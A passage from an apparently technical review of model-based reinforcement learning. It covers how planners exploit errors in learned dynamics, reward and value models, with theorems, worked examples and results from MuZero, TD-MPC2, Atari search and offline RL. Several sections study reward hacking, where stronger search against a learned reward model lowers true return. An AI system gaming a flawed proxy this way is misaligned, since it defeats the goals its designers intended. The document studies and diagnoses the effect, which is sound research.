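The outer steps use the definition of $g$, and the middle step holds because the planner chose $\hat u$. The chosen plan is therefore at most $2g$ worse than the best one. A model with no error on the recorded states can still have an arbitrarily large $g$ if some candidate plan leads to states that were never recorded.

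A finer version of the bound shows which errors matter:

$$D(\hat u)-D(u^\star)\;\le\;\underbrace{\hat D(u^\star)-D(u^\star)}_{\text{best plan looks too costly}}+\underbrace{D(\hat u)-\hat D(\hat u)}_{\text{chosen plan looks too cheap}} .$$

Overestimated costs can also do harm, since the first term is an overestimate, so You and colleagues go too far in concluding that only underestimated costs do. In the three-plan example, the learned dynamics model hid the best plan by overestimating its cost. But an overestimate matters only for the best plan, whereas an underestimate can do harm at any plan the planner considers. A wider search therefore has more chances to find a harmful underestimate.

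The experiments fit the theory, though they are small. Three models for a block-pushing task differed only in their random seeds and had similar held-out losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but planners that used them succeeded 84%, 78% and 92% of the time. Across all the runs, held-out loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while accuracy on the states that the planner's candidates could reach had a correlation of 0.62. These figures are rough because each setting had only three seeds, and choosing models by their accuracy on those states gave no better results than choosing them by their success rates.

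*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) similarly reports that raising the number of training episodes from 25 to 400 cut a model's prediction error 3.4-fold, while the planner's reward stayed statistically equivalent in all ten pairwise comparisons. The task may not depend on the errors that the extra data removed, so this isn't direct evidence that the planner exploits model errors.

### A formal definition

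*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies, not by the size of its errors. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ when transition model $T$ determines what happens next. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$, such as the real environment and a learned copy, are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

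$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

An agent that relied on the learned copy would then prefer the worse of the two policies.

The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, such a set includes every small variation on some policy that gives each action a positive probability. On such a set, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the set of nearly optimal policies also contains an open subset.

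The proof compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises the return under each model. If some change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, a small step in that direction produces a reversed pair, two policies that the models rank in opposite order. If no such change exists at any policy, the two models' gradients always point the same way. The proof then uses the fact that the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities to show that the models must agree on every comparison.

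The theorem shows only that a reversed pair of policies exists. Their returns may differ by a negligible amount, and a given planner may never compare them. The theorem also does not cover a finite list of policies, which a sufficiently accurate model can rank correctly if no two have the same return.

A second theorem limits how large a reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the models' next-state distributions differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance, and the effective horizon is $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. Rearranged, the paper's bound guarantees that no two policies swap places with a gap of more than

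$$\varepsilon=\frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta+H-1}$$

under both models. With $\delta=0.01$ and a horizon of 10, the limit is 0.83 out of a maximum return of 10. With a horizon of 100, it is 49.7 out of 100. The bound is tight, so at long horizons a model with errors of 1% can reverse a comparison between policies whose returns differ by almost half the possible maximum.

### What a perfect component leaves exposed

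The same definition and theorem apply when the transition model is correct but the reward function is not. A reversed pair of policies is then an instance of reward hacking. Replacing the dynamics model with the true simulator therefore stops the planner from exploiting errors in predicted states, but the planner can still exploit errors in the scores that a learned reward model gives to real states.

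A perfect value function can lower an agent's score when the dynamics model is wrong, because it accurately values states that the agent cannot reach. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall into a room worth 10. A perfect value function gives the room a value of 10, so the planner sends the robot into the wall. A learned value function that was not trained on the room might have valued it at 2, and the planner would then have chosen an ordinary plan worth 6.

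The ant robot's planner made mistakes of this sort. It had no learned reward or value function. It measured how far each predicted state was from the goal, and Liu and colleagues measured real outcomes with the same encoder, so the optimism came from the predictions. On tasks that the planner sometimes solved and sometimes failed, 2.34% of its intermediate goals lay inside walls in failed runs, compared with 0.89% in successful ones.

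In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested the reverse case, with perfect dynamics and a learned reward model. The reward model had learned from preferences between pairs of recorded clips, given by people or by a program. At each step, the planner generated 256 plans by varying the actions of a policy that imitated recorded behaviour, tried them in the true simulator and executed a weighted average of them. Lowering a setting called the temperature gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans, so the planner optimises the learned reward more strongly.

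On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, harder search lowered the true return from 480 to 262 with a learned reward model but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. This points clearly to the reward model as the cause of the drop. On Hopper, a simulated hopping task, harder search lowered the return with both the learned model (from 468 to 356) and the true reward (from 575 to 396). The planner there looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls, so the learned reward model cannot be the only cause.

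In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing the correct answers, and 97.6% of the labels that stated a preference matched the true ranking. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but never with hard search, although the imitating policy had succeeded in all 10 of its runs without any search. Across the study's settings, the reward models agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels, yet harder search cut the true return by up to 76%.

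Bakshi and Bose also show how search strength enters the worst case. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the proposed plans. The true gain from choosing among $N$ plans can fall short of the predicted gain by up to

$$\sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{N/k-1},$$

if the planner divides its weight equally among the best $k$. For a single plan out of 256, $s$ is about 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the top score's lead over the average grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the return that the planner can guarantee gets worse without limit as it samples more plans. The worst case arises when nearly all the error falls on the chosen plan, as in the rare-errors example.

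This dependence on search also affects what a component swap measures. In the rare-errors example, suppose the dynamics model causes all the false estimates. Replacing it with perfect dynamics then gains less than 0.02 for a planner that compares 10 plans, 0.24 for one that compares 100, and 3.85 for one that compares 10,000. The same model gets almost none of the blame or all of it, depending on how many plans the planner compares. Researchers who report such a gain therefore also need to report the planner's settings.

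### A simulator that had never seen a fall

A policy trained on a model's predictions can exploit the model too. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied the Robotic World Model, a published neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Designers use such a network as a practice environment where a policy learns to walk.

The network's makers had released one recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, in 10,000 rows, and the robot never falls during it. Singh used this recording to rebuild three simpler versions of the simulator, trained a policy inside each, and ran the policies in a separate physics model. Inside the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In the physics model, the policies fell in all 80 episodes.

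Imagined returns were higher for the policies that failed. Those policies, trained in the rebuilt simulators, had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for a policy trained in the released simulator, which fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the makers' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator.

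The absence of falls is a plausible cause, since the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true history leading up to a real fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted it within 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases. Other possible causes are that the recording covered few walking commands and that the rebuilt simulators lacked the released system's penalty for uncertain predictions. When Singh added that penalty in another rebuild, one policy stood still and another fell in every physics episode, even though this simulator did produce falls. Singh built the physics model, but it was not impossibly hard, since the makers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there.

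More accurate short-range predictions didn't prevent failure either. Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model and tested 18 of the resulting versions. All 18 predicted the physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. How well the makers' policy followed its commands inside each version was a better guide, but this check requires a policy that already works.

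### Planners that exploited their models little

Exploitation is stronger in some settings than in others. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for it in a simulated robot that must reach goals without touching hazards. The paper's gradient-based planner replaces the model near the current plan with a linear approximation, solves the simpler problem and repeats from the new plan. One version starts from its previous plan, and another starts from the better of that plan and one found by sampling. Younger compared both with two planners that use only sampling.

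Younger measured the optimism of each executed plan as the return the model had predicted minus the return the agent then received. The planners' average optimism ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 with a 10-step horizon, from 2.20 to 2.44 with 20 steps, and from 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. The version with a sampled start was no more optimistic than the sampling planners, within measurement uncertainty. The version without a sampled start was the least optimistic planner at 10 steps and the most optimistic at 20 and 30.

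All the planners shared most of this optimism. Some of it arose because Younger had trained the value function to estimate the better outcomes in the data, which inflates every prediction. The differences between planners are therefore better evidence about exploitation than the level of about 2. The rise with the horizon is hard to interpret because each horizon had its own model.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* found the opposite on a maze task. The gap between predicted and real distance to the goal grew as gradient search continued, but was almost zero with a sampling planner. Two differences may explain the disagreement. Younger built the networks to have smooth gradients and penalized large steps away from the current plan. Younger also measured returns while the agent replanned at every step, which lets later plans correct earlier mistakes.

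Spieler and Behnke likewise found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when their gradient-based agent swung up a two-link pendulum. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning limit the effect of model errors. They tested only one task, and they note that models of other environments may be less accurate.

### Training the model on the planner's own trajectories

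If the problem comes from plans missing from the model's training data, an obvious remedy is to train it on them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* tests this remedy. The researchers ran the gradient planner, executed its plans in the true simulator, and continued training the model with the resulting trajectories added to its data. They compared this with adversarial training, which slightly changes recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict correctly despite the changes. The table gives success rates in percent.

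| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on planner trajectories | After adversarial training | Sampling planner, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Passing a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Point maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Training the model on the planner's own trajectories helped on only one task, the maze. Even there, the gap between predicted and real distance did not shrink, so the planner's success can change independently of that gap. Adversarial training reduced the gap and also made predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, while training on planner trajectories hardly changed this smoothness. The paper concludes that more data alone will not make gradient planning reliable. One possible reason is that new data correct the model at plans already tried, and the next search then follows the gradient to errors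 elsewhere.

The remedy worked better for learned rewards. Bakshi and Bose tried several ways to protect their planner, and labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. Their planner samples around a fixed imitation policy, which may keep its later plans close to the labelled ones.

Singh tried the remedy on the walking robot at a much larger scale, using 6 million transitions from the physics model. A quarter of them came from policies trained inside earlier simulators, so the data included the behaviour that had exposed the old errors. The new simulator predicted held-out physics data well over short horizons, but a policy trained inside it still did not walk. The penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately, and its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one over 2,000 updates. Singh later found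 that the training had scaled the robot's measurements badly and had made only about a tenth of a pass through the data, so the data themselves may not have caused the failure.

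## Perfect dynamics at decision time and value functions on unfamiliar states

When further training can't remove a dynamics model's errors, a researcher can have the trained agent plan with the environment's real simulator instead. Every state the planner considers could then really occur. But many of these states follow actions that the agent's policy rarely takes, so the value function may have learned little about them. Its estimates will be too high for some and too low for others, so the optimizer's curse arises again, this time from the value function's errors.

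### Atari agents with an exact emulator

The effect is easiest to see when the value function is the only learned part of the search. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) took trained Atari agents that chose moves from a value function alone and gave them an exact emulator of the games. Before each move, the agent tried every sequence of actions in the emulator up to a fixed depth, added up the exact rewards, and used the value function to estimate the return from the last state.

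In many games this lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play. The fall was usually worst when the agent looked only one step ahead. At one point in Breakout, the ball was dropping and the correct move was left. Without search, the value function ranked left highest. With a one-step search, it gave the state after moving left the lowest value, so the agent moved right. The low value was correct, because the agent was about to lose whatever it did. The values of the states after the other moves were too high, and the agent had rarely made those moves in such positions during training.

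The one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in the game Frostbite. The value function was also less consistent from one step to the next after unusual actions than after the agent's usual ones. The average discrepancy was 1.5 times as large in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite.

Hallak and colleagues explain the fall with a simple model in which value errors average zero but have a larger standard deviation, $\sigma_e$, after an unusual action. In a one-step search in Frostbite, which has 18 actions, the agent's usual action leads to a state whose estimate is right on average. The other 17 actions lead to 17 other states. If these are equally good and their errors are normally distributed, the highest of their estimates is too high by $1.79\,\sigma_e$ on average. In Breakout, which has 4 actions, the average overestimate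 is $0.85\,\sigma_e$. This fits the results, since the fall was largest in Frostbite.

When the researchers subtracted an estimate of this advantage from the unusual actions, search improved on the original agents, and at depth four it more than doubled their typical score. Because the emulator and the value function had not changed, this is good evidence that the overestimates caused the fall. The size of the improvement is less certain because the researchers also tuned the strength of the correction.

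### MuZero with the real simulator

Hamrick and colleagues ran the corresponding swap on MuZero, which has a learned dynamics model to replace and a policy prior to guide its search. They trained agents on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies, Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. The swap experiments covered every task except Go, with ten trained agents per task. They varied the number of simulations per move up to 625, where each simulation adds one state to the search tree. The agents had used 10 to 50 in training.

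Planning with the simulator raised the score by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the ordinary agent. With the learned model and 625 simulations, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points below the ordinary agent, so at that number of simulations, replacing the learned model with the simulator improved the score by more than 2 points. The small gain over the ordinary agent therefore doesn't show that the learned model was nearly perfect.

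Planning at decision time could also add little, because most of MuZero's benefit from search had already gone into its policy prior and value function during training. Agents that used search throughout training but then acted directly from the policy prior still reached 90.3% of the full agent's score, compared with 46.7% for agents that looked only one step ahead in training and also acted without search.

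The simulator had a clearer effect on whether extra search helped. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score.

| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

With the learned model, more search reliably helped in two tasks and reliably hurt in Minipacman. With the simulator, it reliably helped in every task except Hero. The collapse that Hallak and colleagues saw did not occur in these agents, even though their planner also applied the value function to real states that the policy seldom reached.

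### The same value function under a different search

Hamrick and colleagues then also replaced MuZero's usual planner, Monte Carlo tree search, with breadth-first search. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its simulations on promising actions, while breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The breadth-first search ignored the policy prior, so with the simulator in place, the value function was the only learned component it relied on.

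Scores collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, both with the learned model and with the simulator, whose dynamics are perfect. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one whose next state has the highest value. An agent that did this performed much worse than one that followed the policy prior, even though the five states it compared were real and only one move away.

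The new planner differed from the old one in how it used values, as well as in its choice of states. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values it finds after each action and favours the action it tried most often, which limits the influence of a single overestimate. The breadth-first version kept the highest value it found. The five-simulation result in Sokoban makes this difference less of a concern, because an average and a maximum are the same with one state per action. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function has larger errors after actions to which the policy prior assigns low probability. They did not measure those errors directly, but Hallak and colleagues' measurements in Atari support the same explanation.

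Whether perfect dynamics helped depended on the planner. The simulator made additional simulations useful with MuZero's own search. But a researcher who swapped it in with breadth-first search would have seen the agent keep failing, and might have concluded, without a proper test, that the dynamics model was not the problem.

### How the policy prior limits the damage

At each state in its tree, MuZero's search tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

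$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Here $Q$ is the average return found so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is the policy prior's probability for the action, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 and grows slowly with the size of the search. The second term favours rarely tried actions, in proportion to their prior probability.

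For example, suppose the search has a favoured action with an average return of 0.5 and an untried action whose value counts as 0. If the prior gives the untried action a probability of 10%, the search first tries it after about 31 simulations. At 1%, it takes about 1,600. Breadth-first search would try it almost immediately. The prior therefore protects the agent from value errors after unlikely actions, but this protection weakens as the search grows.

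An experiment with unfamiliar mazes fits this account. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some from the same random generator and some with a different, hand-made layout. With the learned model, scores rose slightly and then began to fall at 125 simulations, whereas with the simulator they began to fall only at 3,125. The simulator helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the test mazes.

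The early decline with the learned model probably comes from prediction errors that accumulate along longer paths. The simulator has no such errors, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute the later decline with the simulator to the value function and policy prior. With perfect dynamics, the search could be 25 times as large before extra planning became harmful.

The policy prior also protects the agent from errors in its dynamics model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) removed the value function from MuZero's search and estimated the return from each new state by taking random actions from it. They compared the learned model with the true one, each with the usual prior and with a prior that gave all actions equal probability. With the equal prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in Breakout and a spacecraft-landing task. In a pole-balancing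 task, it did much worse than planning with the true model.

He and colleagues also evaluated every short sequence of actions from sampled states. The learned model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the pole task, the usual prior kept the search closer to likely actions and lowered the prediction error on the paths the search explored.

These findings make it harder to tell which component is at fault. Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search failed with perfect dynamics and a learned value function, while He and colleagues' unguided search failed with learned dynamics and no value function. Both components were unreliable on unusual actions, but much of the problem went unseen because the prior steered the search away from them. An experiment that replaces one component but keeps the prior measures the gain only on the actions that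 the prior lets the search reach.

Hu and Xu found a similar benefit from restricting the search when both the dynamics and the values were learned. Their policy turns random noise into an action that resembles those in the recorded data. The agent succeeded less often when the planner adjusted actions directly than with no planning, but planning helped when it adjusted the noise instead, because the policy still turned the result into an action like the recorded ones.

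### What the simulator reveals besides the next state

Hamrick and colleagues' swap produced its largest gain in Ms. Pacman, where planning with the simulator and 625 simulations more than doubled the score. This gain is also the hardest to interpret, because the simulator contains the hidden moment when the ghosts stop being edible, so the planner can test whether a chase will end well. Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gain may therefore exceed what any realistic model could achieve.

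For example, suppose that chasing a ghost is worth 10 if the ghost stays edible and −10 if it does not, that avoiding it is worth 0, and that from what the agent can see the two outcomes are equally likely. A dynamics model that predicts these probabilities perfectly gives chasing an average value of 0, so the agent can expect no more than 0. An agent with the simulator chases only when it is safe and averages 5. The swap gains 5 points, although the model it replaced was as accurate as the observations allowed. If $s$ is the true state and $o$ the observation, the size of this advantage is

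$$\mathbb E\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\,\big|\,o\big]-\max_a \mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)\,\big|\,o\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

A fairer oracle would draw the hidden part of the state at random from the possibilities consistent with the observations, and score each plan by its average result over many draws. The gain from swapping it in would then reflect only better prediction.

Hallak and colleagues' emulator also contained the full state of each game. This extra information cannot explain why the scores fell, because it should only have helped a planner with accurate values.

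A smaller uncertainty is how MuZero's networks received the simulator's states, which Hamrick and colleagues do not describe. The value function and policy prior take latent states as input. They were trained on latent states that the encoder computed from real observations and on ones that the dynamics model predicted up to five steps ahead. If the researchers encoded each simulated observation afresh, the networks received a familiar form of input even when the situation was unfamiliar. Any other method could have introduced another mismatch and made the simulator look less useful than it was.

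### When deeper search with exact rules makes worse decisions

Researchers had noticed that search could do harm long before they trained neural networks to guide it. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied programs that played artificial two-player games with perfect knowledge of the rules. The programs used minimax search, which assumes that each player chooses the best move for itself. They estimated the value of the positions where the search stopped. In some games, looking further ahead led to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology.

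Search can amplify evaluation errors as it passes values back to the current position. Suppose a player has ten moves, all of which lose, and the evaluation has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring each resulting position as a win for that player. If the errors are independent, the search will wrongly score the current position as a win about 40% of the time. In other positions, search corrects errors, because when a player has several winning moves, the evaluation needs to be right about only one of them. Whether deeper search helps depends on which effect is stronger.

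According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and colleagues found in 2010 that the pathology is worst when players have many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation can give only a few different scores. The designers of the original artificial games set the final outcomes independently of one another. Real games seldom behave like this, although Nau and colleagues found pathology in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

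Nguyen and Ramanujan prove a version of this result for Monte Carlo tree search, in which even the evaluation can be perfect. In the harshest of their games, a player in a winning position has only one move that keeps the win. The table shows how many positions further ahead are wins for the agent if each turn offers ten moves.

| Moves ahead | After the right move | After a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
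| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 90.9% |

The difference is clear in a search that looks one move ahead, but it nearly disappears in a search that averages over all the positions four moves ahead, because most of those positions follow from blunders that a competent player would not make. The dynamics and the values are both exact here, so the averaging loses the information.

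The theorem covers only extreme values of a constant in the search rule that determines how evenly the search spreads its effort. The proof requires this constant to be at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for a search of $N$ positions, or about 330 for 100 positions. MuZero's constant, in a somewhat different rule, is about 1.25. With a constant as large as the proof requires, the search's estimates of which moves are good have almost no effect on which positions it explores. Nguyen and Ramanujan also report pathology in experiments on a range of games from the same family, so other settings may cause it too.

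A planner with perfect components can also fail because it samples action sequences at random and may never try a good one. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states in which one action out of ten moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. The chance that 1,000 random sequences include one that avoids the dead end is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten steps. The exact value function would identify the right action after a single step, but the planner uses it only at the end of each sequence.

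In Go, by contrast, search improved MuZero's play. On the 9×9 board, Hamrick and colleagues' agents won 40% of their games against a program of strong amateur level when they acted from the policy prior alone, and 72% when they searched with 150 simulations per move. Hamrick and colleagues note that the original MuZero paper of 2020 also found that larger searches helped in Go. Most Go positions offer dozens of moves, which by itself should favour pathology. But the policy prior excludes most of those moves in practice, the value function can give finely graded scores, and positions one move apart often have similar prospects. These differences are a plausible explanation for why search helped, though none of these experiments varied them in Go.

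### The gap between planner and policy in TD-MPC2

In TD-MPC2, the agent for simulated robots, the planner gathers the data that train the value function, so it also affects which value errors remain after training. Lin and colleagues give an example with six states, two of which end the episode. When an episode starts on the left, an agent that plans one step ahead always reaches the better ending, so its overestimate of the other ending is never corrected. That overestimate then misleads the agent when an episode starts on the right. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to the overestimated ending early and corrected the error.

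Lin and colleagues measured error by comparing the value estimates with the returns of the policy prior acting alone. The error was 746% on a task where a humanoid has to climb up and down slides. Other researchers used different comparisons and got different results, even for the direction of the error.

| Measurement | Whose return the estimate should match | Result for TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Its own policy prior | Overestimates, from 15% to 2,159% |
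| Chang and colleagues | Its own planner | Overestimates, especially on tasks where planning hurts |
| Spieler and Behnke | A stronger agent's policy, on a running dog | Underestimates |

The results are compatible. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that TD-MPC2's policy prior is usually weaker than its planner. Even a perfect estimate of the prior's return would therefore be too low for an agent that keeps planning. Spieler and Behnke tested the value function on episodes from a much better agent, which reached states that TD-MPC2 had rarely or never seen. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner gave almost the same low value to every episode. The version trained with the planner gave more accurate values, probably because planning had led it to try better actions. The planner can therefore correct underestimates of good actions without correcting overestimates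 of other actions.

Lin and colleagues tested their explanation by training the policy prior so that it stayed close to the actions the planner had taken. They did not change the planner or how the dynamics model was trained. The overestimation fell greatly, and the average return on a set of humanoid tasks more than doubled. On seven other tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, the average gain was slight.

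Chang and colleagues took MR.Q, an agent that learns a dynamics model much like TD-MPC2's but acts without planning, and gave it TD-MPC2's planner during training. MR.Q's final score fell on 16 of 17 tasks. Planning helped TD-MPC2 on 12 of the same 17, although the two agents' dynamics models were about equally accurate. On the humanoid standing task, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, even though MR.Q estimated the value of its plans more accurately than TD-MPC2 did.

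Adding the planner made MR.Q overestimate its returns on nearly every task. The one task where planning helped was also the one with the least overestimation. To counter this, Chang and colleagues built a new agent that scores each plan with the lowest of ten value estimates. When they used the average of the ten instead, the agent's normalized score fell from 1.54 to 1.21 on one set of tasks, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 on another. Overestimation at decision time therefore matters much more in some environments than in others. Chang and colleagues suggest that it matters less where rewards are frequent and episodes do not end early.

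In all these experiments, the planner had influenced what the value function learned, and none of them replaced TD-MPC2's dynamics model with the real simulator. That swap would not change the value function's errors. The planner looks only three steps ahead, so on a long task most of a plan's estimated return comes from the value function. Predicting those three steps exactly could not correct a value estimate that is wrong by a factor of twenty.

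## Perfect dynamics during training and the collapse of offline agents

A researcher can also replace the dynamics model with the simulator while the agent is still learning. This is a retrained swap, because the value function and the policy then learn from the simulator's transitions. In the three-plan example, retraining let the agent correct its bad value estimate, and it should work whenever the value function can learn from the states that perfect dynamics produce. But it failed badly in a widely used family of agents that learn from recorded data. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that perfect dynamics lowered the score on one walking task from 87.7 to 7.2.

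### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from a fixed dataset, without further contact with the environment. This suits fields such as healthcare and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The main difficulty comes from bootstrapping. To update the value of a recorded action, the agent must estimate the value of the action its own policy would take next. If the dataset does not contain that action, the estimate is a guess, and the policy favours actions whose values are overestimated. An online agent could correct these estimates by trying the actions, but an offline agent can't.

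A model-based offline agent tries the action in a learned dynamics model instead. Its designers first train this model on the recordings, usually as an ensemble of networks that learn separately from the same data. The agent then generates rollouts, which are imagined runs that start from a recorded state and last $k$ steps inside the model, and stores the imagined transitions. The value function and policy learn from a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions, and the cycle repeats with the new policy. Prediction errors accumulate along a rollout, so designers usually set $k$ between 1 and 5, even though an episode can last 1,000 steps.

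Most of these agents also subtract an uncertainty penalty from each imagined reward, to stop the policy from exploiting the model where data is scarce. The penalty grows with the model's uncertainty, often measured by how much the networks in the ensemble disagree. An exact simulator has no such uncertainty, so the penalty is zero everywhere once the simulator replaces the ensemble.

### States that serve only as targets

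For a transition from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

This update changes the estimate at $s$ using the estimate at $s'$. In a full episode, the agent then acts from $s'$, so the estimate there is also updated. The estimate at the last state of a short rollout is updated only if another rollout reaches that state before its own end.

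Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if no rollout can ever reach it early enough. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability density of state $s$ after $t$ steps of policy $\pi$ from the recorded starting states. With deterministic dynamics, $s$ is edge-of-reach when

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s)>0\ \text{ for some }\pi,\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s)=0\ \text{ for every }\pi\text{ and every }t<k .$$

The paper lists only the steps from 1 to $k-1$, but step 0 has to count too because starting states also receive updates. With random dynamics, nearly every state has some tiny chance of appearing early, so the second condition becomes a density below a small threshold. The condition has to cover every $\pi$ because, if only the current policy were considered, it would include states that a later policy may reach sooner, correcting their values. No amount of imagined data can correct the value of an edge-of-reach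 state.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of numbered positions. At position 0, the left end, it can stay and earn 1 or move right and earn nothing. Everywhere else it can move left or right, and it earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best plan is to go to position 0 and stay, so position 0 is worth 10. The recordings contain positions 0 and 1, rollouts last two steps, and the dynamics are exact. A rollout from position 1 can reach position 2 after one step and position 3 after two, so position 3 is edge-of-reach. Its true value is 7.29, because the agent could walk back to position 0, but the value function estimates it at 20. The table shows where the other values settle if that estimate stays at 20.

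| Position | Action | Reward | Next position | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 0 | Right | 0 | 1 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 2 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 1 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 3 | 18.0 | 6.6 |

Moving right looks best everywhere, so the agent walks away from the only reward in the corridor, even though every transition in the table is correct. Position 3 appears as a next position but never as a starting one, so no row can correct its estimated value. Setting that estimate alone to 7.29 would restore all six true values.

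Much of the harm comes from maximization. The policy picks the action with the highest value, so overestimates spread backwards through the targets far more than underestimates do. If the wrong estimate had been 2 instead of 20, the agent would have avoided position 3 and lost nothing. Sims and colleagues prove that an error of $\epsilon$ in the last state can add up to $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate for step $t$. With their discount factor of 0.99 and five-step rollouts, 95% of the error can reach the start.

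In the corridor, the errors stay below 20. A neural network's errors can grow larger because its estimates affect one another. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that values at untrained states drift as the network's shared parameters change. Suppose the network always rates position 3 at 20% above position 2. Each update then multiplies the value of position 2 by $0.9\times1.2=1.08$, so the estimates grow without limit.

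### Scores with the true dynamics

Sims and colleagues ran their tests on recordings of three simulated bodies. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent, "mixed" ones from such an agent's training history, and half of the "medium-expert" ones come from an expert. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Each cell shows the score with learned dynamics, then with true dynamics, averaged over six runs.

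| Body | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The average score falls from 96.7 with learned dynamics to 38.5 with true dynamics. The learned-dynamics scores come from MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty. The true-dynamics scores apply to any method of this type, since these methods all follow the same procedure without their penalties.

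HalfCheetah hardly changed on two of its three datasets. (The two true-dynamics results are identical to the last printed digit in both mean and spread, so one may be a copying error.) This exception doesn't contradict the explanation, which requires both that edge-of-reach states exist and that the policy moves toward them. But it means that short rollouts with exact dynamics don't always make the agent collapse.

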